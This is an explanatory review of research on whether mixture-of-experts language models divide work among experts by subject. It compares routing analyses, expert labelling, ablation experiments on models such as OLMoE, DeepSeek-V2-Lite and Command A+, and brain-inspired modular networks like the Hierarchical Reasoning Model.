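Vocabulary explains part of OLMoE's pattern. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated how often each expert was the router's first choice for a given word or word fragment. In the seventh layer, one expert was the first choice for "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Thursday" every time they occurred. Another was the first choice for most occurrences of "daughter", "husband" and other family words, and was among the most used experts for books. A third handled measurements and abbreviations such as "sq" and "GHz", and was active on both arXiv and GitHub but rarely on books. In a count by source, the family and measurement experts could look like experts in literature and science, but the pattern may only reflect that novels mention families and papers mention units.

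In OLMoE's later layers, the router's choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read.

### The same few experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that MoE models depend on the same small set of experts whatever the subject. They ran three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they merged into nine groups such as physics, the humanities, and business and law. For each group, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and ranked the experts. An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80 per cent of the groups, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token. They kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank, and they call these experts a standing committee.

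The table gives the committees in the three layers per model that the paper's main text examines.

| Model | Routed experts (active) | Shared experts | Committee size | Share of routing weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 0 | 2–3 | 30–44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 0 | 3–5 | 51–67 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 2 | 3–4 | 61–71 |

The highest figure, 70.5 per cent, is for four routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On average, each had about 36 times the weight of an expert outside the committee. This model also has two shared experts, which should have made such generalists unnecessary. Across all layers, the top experts for any two subject groups had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in every model. Two sets of eight have an overlap of 0.78 if they share seven members and 1 if they share all eight, so most pairs of subjects differed by at most one expert.

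However, Wang, Xu and colleagues normally read the router only at the last token of each question, when the model is about to choose an answer letter, whether the question is about chemistry or law. If the prompts also end in the same words, the last token is identical. Since OLMoE's later layers route largely by the next token, routing there would probably be similar across subjects even in a model whose experts specialised strongly by subject.

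The concentration is also hard to reconcile with load balancing, which made OLMoE use its experts fairly evenly on ordinary web text. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text, but they measured only one position per passage, which isn't enough to tell how a model treats the whole passage.

The committee's membership is not very stable either. When they cut the number of active experts in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39 per cent of the original members remained, and with four, only 17 per cent did. They acknowledge that the committee can partly reorganise.

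They also propose that the committee handles grammar and the framing of questions while other experts supply subject knowledge. The evidence is a chart of words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" that repeatedly activated committee members. To appear in the chart, a word had to activate the same expert in at least three subject groups. Common words meet that condition easily and chemical symbols rarely can, so the method favours this conclusion. Masking committee members cut the exam score sharply, but there was no comparison with masking random experts.

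### Similar states go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ask why routing should follow subjects at all. Their starting point is that the router only multiplies a token's internal state $x$ by a matrix $W_r$. For two tokens with states $x$ and $x'$, the scores can differ by no more than

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Suppose this factor is 2 and the two states are 0.1 apart. The two lists of scores are then at most 0.2 apart, and the gap between any two experts' scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.2$, or about 0.28. If the weakest chosen expert leads the best rejected one by more than that for the first token, the second token must go to exactly the same experts.

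This simple bound is loose because the matrix may stretch most in directions where real states hardly vary. Their version measures the stretching and the distance only in the directions where the data vary most, and adds a small remainder for the others. In all five models they tested, tokens with similar states got similar scores.

Very different states can also get the same scores, because a state has many more numbers than there are experts and the matrix discards much of the information. The measurements include many pairs of dissimilar tokens with similar scores. The bound supports only the claim that similar states are sufficient to explain similar expert use, though the paper's abstract calls them "both necessary and sufficient".

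On this account, an apparent expert in mathematics exists because the model represents mathematical text distinctively. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 of mathematical web text. Pairs of passages from different collections had less similar states than pairs from the same collection, and the more two passages' states differed, the less similar their expert use tended to be. The account is compatible with a division by subject, but explaining that division would mean explaining why the model gives texts on one subject similar states, rather than how the router works. The account also doesn't show that the representation came first, since the experts train together with the layers that produce the states and may help to shape them.

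Load balancing changes which similarities between tokens affect routing. Each token's state can be written as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens have in common and $\xi_i$ is what sets token $i$ apart. The router's scores are then $W_r\mu + W_r\xi_i$. Suppose the router picks one of two experts for each token. If the common part adds 3 to the first expert's score and 0 to the second's, and the individual part changes each score by at most 1, the router always picks the first expert. To spread the tokens across both experts, the router has to learn weights for which the common part adds the same amount to both scores. Equal additions don't change the softmax output, so the differences between tokens then determine the choice.

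Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for a simplified penalty and small scores. They suggest it may explain why Qiu and colleagues, who balanced the load over small batches of text, got a model that used its experts the same way for every topic. The tokens in a small batch may share a subject, and what they share varies greatly from one batch to the next, so the router has no stable signal to learn from. Lasy and colleagues make the complementary argument that balancing within small batches splits subjects up.

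The router suppressed the common direction in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, which trained with a balancing penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its load without one. The comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the models also trained with different optimisers and because tokens in Trinity-Mini did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

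### Where routing stops following the content

In three further tests, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the content of a text can be a poor predictor of which experts process it. In one, they gave three MoE models solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, and compared the experts that handled most of the tokens in each solution. Solutions to the same problem by two different language models shared only about 60 per cent of these experts, no more than solutions to two different problems by the same language model. The way a model writes therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. Because every text was mathematical, this test can't show whether mathematics as a whole has its own experts.

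In another test, the researchers gave a model pairs of requests, such as requests to explain two different concepts in the same style. While reading the requests, the model used nearly the same experts for both. Once it began to answer, the experts it used stayed similar for some pairs and differed sharply for others, with no sign in the prompts of which would happen.

In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon went to almost the same experts. The routing differed only as the model generated its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that this model begins its answers in a fixed format, so its last layers prepare the same opening whatever the prompt. ERNIE-4.5, which does not produce such reasoning output, showed no comparable convergence. The result adds to the doubts about the standing committee, because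 routing may depend least on the subject at the end of a prompt.

### Experts as narrow specialists

Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts perform specific tasks that are much narrower than a subject. They labelled hundreds of experts in three models by this procedure:

1. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the model's internal state most. They measured the change at each token as the router's weight times the size of the expert's output, $p_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$.
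2. A language model read these passages, together with the words that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description.
3. A language model then used the description to sort 20 further passages, ten in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts were.

Most descriptions reached an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for scientific papers. Another, near the input, completes chemical word endings such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Some labels do look like subjects, including one for patents and legal documents, so Herbst and colleagues don't deny that such experts exist.

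The researchers checked 30 experts in OLMoE with sentences written to fit the experts' labels. For an expert on common phrases, the sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and the test measures whether the expert makes "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. This is an easy test to pass, because OLMoE runs only eight experts in each layer, so any active expert that helps at all is in the top eight.

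On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80 per cent of the time. Eight of the 64 experts are active at once, so random selection would leave it inactive 87.5 per cent of the time. The test shows that the experts respond to what their labels describe, but not that they rarely respond to anything else.

Herbst and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on labels. They sorted the vocabulary into groups, varying the number from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones, and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts differed from the average far more on the narrow groups than on the broad ones. They took this as evidence against broad subject specialists. But merging groups can never increase this measure of difference, so narrow groups tend to give higher scores for any expert. Even an expert that promoted only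 biological terms would probably score higher on the narrow groups.

### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts respond to narrow patterns but argue that each expert responds to many patterns with little in common, which they call superposed specialisation. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. They expect an expert to take topics that seldom occur together, rather than topics from one subject, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, because the expert can then use the same parameters for separate computations with little interference.

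As in the opening example of Expert 2, they took the internal features that best predict the router's choice, here 20 per expert, and sorted their descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single coherent subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. With features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters, the expected number of different clusters is

$$50 \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

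The actual averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. So the experts are somewhat more coherent than a random collection, but much closer to random than to a single subject. The gap from chance may be even smaller, because clusters of unequal size would lower the random figure. But a broad subject could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so one cluster per expert is a strict version of the hypothesis that experts divide the work by subject.

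The two groups disagree over how well a short description fits an expert. When Lasy and colleagues applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, the short descriptions scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts, they scored exactly zero. Descriptions that listed many features scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the two models.

Much of the gap between 0.31 and the original scores of over 0.8 comes from the scoring. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so always answering "active" would give an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15 per cent of the passages active, which lowers that baseline to 0.26, and they required a closer match to the description. Herbst and colleagues also chose the active passages from those in which the expert had its greatest effect. Together, the scores therefore show that one sentence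 can describe an expert's strongest contributions but not everything the router sends to it.

Both findings could be true if an expert writes strongly to the model's internal state when it closes a bracket and barely at all on most other tokens. The router's choices would then make it look like more of a generalist than it is. If the expert instead produces substantial output on all 11 or so clusters, the single label is misleading. Measuring the size of the expert's output for each of its features would help decide between these possibilities.

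### Subjects inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, look for subjects among the neurons inside the experts. An expert's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons. For a neuron with activation $a(t)$ on token $t$, in an expert to which the router gives weight $p(t)$, they define importance as

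$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\, a(t)\big)^2}$$

where $w$ is the direction in which the neuron writes, and $p(t)$ is zero if the expert isn't active. They used text on mathematics, medicine and programming, as well as chat and Chinese text, and split each set into halves. For each half, they selected the most important 6.25 per cent of the neurons in every layer.

Across six models, selections from two halves of the same set shared 58 to 74 per cent of their neurons. Selections from different sets shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent expected by chance. The pattern is only partly due to each type of text activating certain experts. When Zhou and colleagues kept the number of selected neurons in each expert but drew the neurons at random, the overlap within a set was 22 to 40 percentage points lower.

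They then checked which experts contain the neurons they had selected for only one set. They measured enrichment, which is lift calculated with neurons instead of tokens, so most of the subject-specific neurons in an enriched expert may still belong to other sets. In each model, 13 to 23 per cent of experts were significantly enriched for a given set, and together these experts held at least two thirds of the set's exclusive neurons. The router also sent them a larger share of the tokens from their own set than from the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

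The sets differ in more than subject, since they include another language and computer code. Zhou and colleagues found that format also affected which neurons were selected. The neurons selected for free-form and multiple-choice text from the same area overlapped by 35 per cent on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent within one format. So a neuron that looks specific to medicine may be partly specific to medical exam questions. The importance score also includes the router's weight, so some agreement with routing is automatic. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was active, the link between enrichment and routing weakened but remained.

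### What the accounts agree and disagree on

| Account | What it measures | Typical role of an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Router weights, usually at a question's last token | A few generalists serve all subjects |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Internal states and router scores | Whatever the similar states have in common |
| Herbst and colleagues | The expert's largest outputs | One narrow task |
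| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict the router's choice | Many unrelated patterns |
| Zhou and colleagues | Contributions of single neurons | A mixture with a leaning towards some subjects |

Many of these findings differ because they describe experts at different scales. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets will receive an unusually large share of arXiv papers, so counting its tokens by source makes it look like a science expert, while reading its largest outputs makes it look like a bracket expert. If it also receives unrelated tokens, a list of its features will show a mixture. Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings, because neurons for a subject can cluster in certain experts without making up the whole expert. The geometric account is compatible with all of this, since it explains which tokens go to the same expert but not what the expert does with them.

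The findings about the standing committee and the enriched experts still conflict, because the two studies examined versions of the same two models. Wang, Xu and colleagues found nearly the same top experts for every subject in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhou and colleagues found that the experts enriched for one type of text received a share of its tokens 26 percentage points larger than their share of other text. The result from Zhou and colleagues is better evidence about ordinary use, because it covers all the tokens in a text. But it compares material as different as code and Chinese, while the other study compares English exam questions, so neither is much evidence of how a model divides subjects such as biology and law in continuous English prose.

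None of these studies supports the idea that each subject has its own expert. Lasy and colleagues point out that reports of experts for a language or for programming show that those experts help process such text, but not that they process nothing else.

### Early routing and later learning

The division of tokens forms early in training. After 1 per cent of OLMoE's training, up to about 60 per cent of the router's choices matched those of the finished model, and after 40 per cent, up to about 80 per cent did. How the experts process their tokens takes longer to settle. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE and found that the ranking of neurons by importance changed more than the ranking of whole experts. The neuron rankings in the first and last versions from the main phase of training had a correlation of only 0.34. An expert can therefore keep receiving much the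 same tokens while the neurons that matter inside it change, and a routing chart would not show this.

The router also does not always choose good experts. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept four trained models fixed and compared the router's chosen experts with other combinations of the same size. They scored each combination by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct chain of reasoning. The router's preferences matched the scores well on tokens that the model predicted confidently. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard problems, the preferences were uninformative, and some combinations that the router did not choose scored higher. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, where the loss depends only on the experts that run and load balancing depends only on overall use. A router may therefore repeatedly send difficult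 mathematical steps to the same experts when others in the same layer would handle them better.

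## Does removing a group of experts remove the ability it seems to hold?

Routing alone is weak evidence of what experts do, so Salomone and colleagues removed whole groups of experts from Command A+, an open-weights model that Cohere released in 2026. The model has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of which are active for each token. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed ones.

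### Six groups fixed in advance

Salomone and colleagues first ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert. They used these weights to form six groups, each containing the 16 routed experts with the highest lift for one kind of text. Three groups were for languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and three for abilities (mathematics, code and general reasoning). They wrote down the groups and their expected roles before removing any experts, a practice known as pre-registration.

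To remove a group, they set the router's scores for its members to minus infinity in every layer, so the router picks the next-ranked experts. Each token still passes through eight experts, and the test measures how well the remaining experts can replace the missing ones.

A group counted as a module for its ability if it met two conditions:

1. Removing it harmed that ability more than removing 16 random experts did. The threshold was the average harm plus two standard deviations, estimated from about ten random draws.
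2. The largest harm to any other ability was at most one third of the harm to its own.

Salomone and colleagues had registered the looser version of this rule, which uses the measured values directly. The strict version allows for sampling error by using 95 per cent confidence intervals. The lower end of the interval for the harm to the group's own ability, $L$, must exceed the random threshold, and the upper end of the interval for the largest side effect, $U$, must be below $L/3$.

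### One clear pass

The table gives the main results. Harm is the rise in loss, in nats, measured on Wikipedia articles for the languages and on correct answers for the abilities.

| Group | Harm to own ability (interval) | Random threshold | Largest side effect | Looser rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
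| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

Removing the Arabic group raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats, which multiplied perplexity by about 6 ($e^{1.80}$), from 8.2 to 49. This harm was above the random threshold of 0.64. The largest side effect was 0.43 nats in English, or 0.24 times the harm to Arabic. The limit is one third of that harm, or 0.60. The strict rule lowers the limit to 1.73/3, or 0.58, and the Arabic group still passed.

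Performance on English did get worse, since a rise of 0.43 nats increases perplexity by about half. But removing any 16 experts does some damage, and the random thresholds for the three languages lie between 0.42 and 0.64, so much of the harm to English may have nothing to do with Arabic. This general damage makes every group look less selective, especially groups with a small effect of their own. The Chinese group failed because of a side effect of 0.37 nats, which removing random experts might also have caused. Subtracting the average random damage from both the group's own effect and its side effect would have been a fairer test of selectivity.

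The table also reports the side effects of removing a language group only for other languages, and of removing a skill group only for other skills, so it doesn't show whether removing the Arabic group harms mathematics.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that the Arabic group passed because a router can easily separate Arabic by its script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. But the Chinese group failed, even though Chinese also has its own script. The researchers acknowledge that one success isn't enough to explain what makes Arabic special.

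### Why Spanish, mathematics and code changed verdict

The Spanish result depended on the texts. On translated passages from FLoRes-200, a standard collection, removing the Spanish group harmed Spanish selectively. On Wikipedia articles, removing it harmed Spanish by 1.23 nats and Arabic by 0.43. The group passed the looser rule by 0.002 but failed the strict one, because the harm to Arabic exceeded 0.41, a third of the harm to Spanish. The Spanish and Arabic groups share two experts, which Salomone and colleagues mention as a possible cause. But two random groups of 16 experts out of 128 would share two on average, so the overlap is no sign of a special link.

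The main experiments used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. In a rerun at full precision, the Arabic group passed again with almost the same figures, but the Spanish group failed even the looser rule, by 0.015. No other verdict changed.

For mathematics, the result depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured harm. Removing the mathematics group had only a small side effect on general reasoning when they measured the loss on correct answers. When the model had to solve problems itself, the removal lowered its accuracy by 0.16 on mathematics and by 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The drop on MMLU-Pro was therefore about two thirds as large as the drop on mathematics. They explain that solving a problem requires reasoning that many subjects share, whereas predicting a short answer requires little of it. This explanation is plausible, but the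 mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the drop of 0.16 represents just four of them.

The code group showed the opposite pattern. Removing it raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematical text by 0.62, so it was important for code but not selective. The model's accuracy on 60 programming problems did not change, but that is too few problems to tell whether the model needs the group to write working programs. On correct answers, the group missed the looser rule by 0.009.

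The strict count of one module in six is therefore more stable than the looser count of three, which small changes could raise or lower. Both counts come from one model. The accuracy tests used 25, 60 and 80 questions and were each run once, and with only ten random draws, the standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter. There was also no negative control, such as a model known to have no specialised experts, so it is unknown how often the method finds a module where none exists.

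The grouping method may also have hidden some selectivity. Each group appears to use the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so a set of numbers chosen for its overall lift can include many experts that rarely handle the subject. Removing groups chosen separately for each layer might do less harm to other subjects.

### Do routing statistics predict the damage?

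Salomone and colleagues chose their groups of experts by routing alone. For five of the six, removing the group harmed its associated ability more than removing random groups did. Lift is therefore somewhat useful for finding the experts a subject needs, but it is a poor way to find experts that no other subject needs.

For single experts, the link between routing and importance is much weaker. Engmann and colleagues found that four routing and activity statistics did not reliably predict the harm from removing one expert at one token. To check whether their experiment could have detected a link, they ranked the active experts by the weight the router gave each one for that token. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the top-ranked expert did more harm than removing the bottom-ranked one, by 0.23 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that 200 positions were enough to detect a link.

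That evidence is thin because their procedure required two statistical tests to agree, and the second gave a p-value of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed an almost equal effect of 0.22 in another model for the same reason. The experiment can therefore rule out a strong link but not a weak one, and they claim no more than that.

Developers can shrink a model by pruning it, which means deleting the experts that seem least important. Engmann and colleagues also conclude that almost any way of choosing which experts to delete will seem to work in OLMoE's early and middle layers, because those layers are so redundant. In the last layer, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by 0.43 nats. The median rise was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats on the worst-affected 5 per cent of tokens. An average can therefore hide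 the fact that an expert is essential for a few tokens, even if it is unnecessary for most.

Removing many components at once can do far more damage. Zhou and colleagues switched off the 10 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most to one type of text. Without the neurons for code, none of their six models solved more than 0.4 per cent of the problems in two programming tests. Without those for mathematics, none exceeded 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best model had scored 97 per cent. Removing a random 10 per cent of neurons never lowered a model's score on any task by more than 16 points.

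These neurons are necessary for the tasks, but the experiment can't show that they are used only for those tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the missing neurons, and the sets of neurons they removed included some that also ranked highly for other types of text. A model that could no longer write coherent sentences would also have failed the programming tests.

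### One expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 32 in Command A+

Two experiments on widely used experts seem to contradict each other. Wang, Xu and colleagues identified standing committees, small groups of experts that rank highly for nearly every subject, in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then masked the committee in one layer at a time and tested the model on MMLU. The results for three of the eleven layers are below.

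| Layer | Experts masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

In layer 10, masking a single expert removed three quarters of the correct answers. By contrast, when Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts most shared across different kinds of text in Command A+, accuracy on MMLU-Pro declined gradually, by only about 0.11 in total. They conclude that these experts are largely redundant, while Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts they studied a "computational backbone".

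Much of the damage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be a failure to give answers in the expected form. The share of wrong answers barely changed, while the share of correct ones fell by almost as much as the share of missing ones rose. A model that had lost its knowledge could still guess among the four options and be right about 25 per cent of the time. With layer 26 masked, only 5 per cent of the answers given were right (0.03 out of 0.62). Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score so far below chance, which suggests a problem with how the model produced its answers or how the researchers scored them.

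The choice of experts makes this more likely. Wang, Xu and colleagues picked committee members by their weight at the last token of the question, so masking them disables the experts most involved in starting an answer. Salomone and colleagues measured expert use over whole texts, so their 32 experts may not be especially involved in starting an answer.

The models also differ. Command A+ has over ten times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V2-Lite and twice as many routed experts per layer, and its routing is less concentrated. Half of its experts carry about 62 per cent of the routing weight, whereas the single masked expert in layer 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite carried 24 per cent at the last token. The remaining experts in Command A+ may be better able to take over from those removed. The description of the DeepSeek experiment also leaves open whether other experts replaced the masked ones or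 the model ran with fewer.

Neither result had an adequate control. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the committees with random experts or with other experts that the router used equally often. The 0.11 figure for Command A+ comes from 80 questions, so it is uncertain by several points.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better-controlled evidence on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing two of the model's experts lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 41.8, while removing random ones left it at 55.1. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing three of 6,144 experts lowered the score from 77.8 to 56.0. The experts whose removal lowered the scores occasionally produce extremely large values, which the model's attention mechanism relies on regardless of the subject.

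A few experts can therefore matter to everything a model does, so the severe damage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is plausible. But none of the masked committees included either of the two experts that Su and colleagues found. Their undamaged model also scored 55 per cent where Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded 39, so the two teams must have posed or scored the questions differently. An experiment could measure how much of the damage is specific to the committees by masking them, separately masking equally used experts in the same layers, and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters.

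### Separate experts for language and task

The strongest case for a broad division of labour concerns language. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how often each expert was active on a particular kind of text and on general English text. For example, an expert active on 45 per cent of mathematical tokens and 10 per cent of general ones has a difference of 0.35. With the threshold for this difference set at 0.3, no expert in any of four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, was both a language expert and an expert in mathematics or medicine.

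Few experts pass such a high threshold, so a lack of overlap is not very surprising. In the 16 middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, only nine of 512 experts qualified for mathematics, and two unrelated sets of that size could easily share no members. Salomone and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in Qwen3 with their own measure. Sets of experts for two languages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+ the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its weak separation may not be typical of other models. The team used Qwen3 as a positive control, but they report only a routing result for it, which doesn't show that their removal test would have found selective groups there.

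Bandarkar and colleagues found that they could suppress many language experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, with little harm. Suppressing language experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, caused large drops in performance. They then raised the router's scores for mathematics experts in the middle layers while the models solved problems in ten languages other than English. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3 and from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE. In gpt-oss-20b, where they forced the router to choose these experts, it rose from 68.9 to 71.5. Accuracy in English fell slightly in all three models.

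Boosting experts in slightly different layers made performance worse, which suggests that the gains came from the particular experts chosen. But the gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold and the boost's strength for each model. The results support a link between these experts and mathematics in several languages. They don't show whether the experts matter only for mathematics, because that would require measuring the effect on unrelated tasks.

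### Removing something narrower than a subject

Removal seems more selective when the target is small. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes an attempt to find the experts a model needs for a single fact.

*Knowledge Localization* removed the experts chosen for each of 381 questions from the model GLM-4.5-Air. The model could then no longer answer 69 of the questions correctly in any language, but it still answered the other 82 per cent correctly in at least one. Removing experts chosen for a different question did only slightly more harm than removing random ones, which is good evidence that the method is selective.

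Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied individual experts in small models with about 80 million parameters. Their router places each token and expert in a shared space and picks the four experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Each of the 1,024 experts in a layer can read only one direction in the model's internal state and write only one, so the words an expert makes more likely directly indicate its role. One expert, for example, promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

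Blocking an expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34 per cent, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place words by 23 per cent. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because only four of 1,024 experts are active at a time, so a random one would rarely have been in use. Rewriting the output of an expert for places gave a more convincing result, lowering the probability of place words by 46 per cent and changing nothing on unrelated prompts.

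Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts. The researchers judged that only about 15 per cent of the experts had one clear meaning. Models with an ordinary router responded to similar interventions, so the control probably comes from the very narrow experts and not from the geometric router. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that this control would extend to full-sized experts in large models, which can read and write many directions at once.

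## Do modules modelled on the brain take on the functions they are named after?

Some designers use ideas from neuroscience to divide a model into modules, which they name after mental functions such as planning, social reasoning or working memory. Unlike most experts in a language model, these modules have a stated role, but the role is much vaguer than "find the dogs". Nobody can write down the correct output of a planning module for a given puzzle, so researchers have to compare the modules' internal states or remove modules and see what changes.

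### A slow planner and a fast worker

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a small network of the same name (HRM) for solving puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. It has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast module for detailed computation, an arrangement copied from the brain, where higher regions tend to work on longer timescales than lower ones. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids. Some far larger language models of the time scored less, including o3-mini-high with 34.5 per cent.

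Each module has its own internal state, $z_L$ for the fast module and $z_H$ for the slow one. If $x$ is the encoded puzzle, the two updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(x, z_H, z_L) \quad \text{(at every timestep)}$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L, z_H) \quad \text{(only at every } T\text{-th timestep, after the fast module)}$$

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the state on the left.

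With $T = 4$ and eight timesteps, the fast module updates eight times and the slow module twice, at steps 4 and 8. An output layer then turns $z_H$ into an answer. The model makes several passes over the same puzzle, each starting from the final states of the previous one. During training it receives a correction after every pass, which Wang, Li and colleagues call deep supervision.

The wiring guarantees that the slow module never receives the puzzle directly and that the fast module never supplies the answer directly, but this doesn't make the slow module a planner. The two modules have the same architecture and size, and the loss depends only on the answer, apart from a term that teaches the model when to stop. Because the answer is read directly from the slow module's state, $z_H$, after every pass, training most directly rewards that module for holding a good answer, whether or not it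 also holds a plan.

### Do the two modules differ?

To see whether training had made the modules different, Wang, Li and colleagues recorded their states while the model solved Sudoku puzzles. They then calculated each module's participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions its states use:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the states along their principal directions. If the states vary in four directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the ratio is 16/4, or 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variance is in one direction.

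| | Fast module | Slow module |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.09 | 40.75 |
| After training | 30.22 | 89.95 |

Before training, the modules were nearly alike, and after it the slow module's ratio was about three times the fast module's. Wang, Li and colleagues compare this with the mouse cortex, where the ratio also increases from lower to higher areas, by a factor of about 2.25.

The comparison with the untrained network is good evidence that training made the modules different, but the difference has a simpler explanation than planning. By the end, $z_H$ has to hold a different solution for each Sudoku, so across a hundred puzzles it will vary in many directions even if all the planning happens elsewhere. This could also explain why the slow module's ratio rose as the number of puzzles went from 10 to 100, while the fast module's stayed level.

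Wang, Li and colleagues also decoded the answer the model would have given at each timestep. In mazes, it seemed to explore several paths at once and then drop the blocked ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to try out digits and backtrack. Every decoded answer passes through the slow module and the output layer, so these answers show how the solution develops but not which module plans. The researchers call the evidence from dimensionality correlational and leave open whether the model needs the difference in dimensionality to perform well.

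### Training without the slow module

The modules could differ without the difference affecting the model's scores. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by replacing the two four-layer modules with a single eight-layer module that updates at every step. The single-module version performed about as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They conclude that the slow module does not contribute significantly to performance.

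This seems to contradict the original work, where an eight-layer Transformer of the same size failed completely on hard Sudokus and mazes after training on 1,000 examples. But the two models in that comparison differed in more than the number of modules. In describing their gain on ARC-AGI, Wang, Li and colleagues say they both replaced the Transformer with the hierarchical design and added the mechanism that decides how many passes to make. The repeated passes may therefore account for much of the gap in performance.

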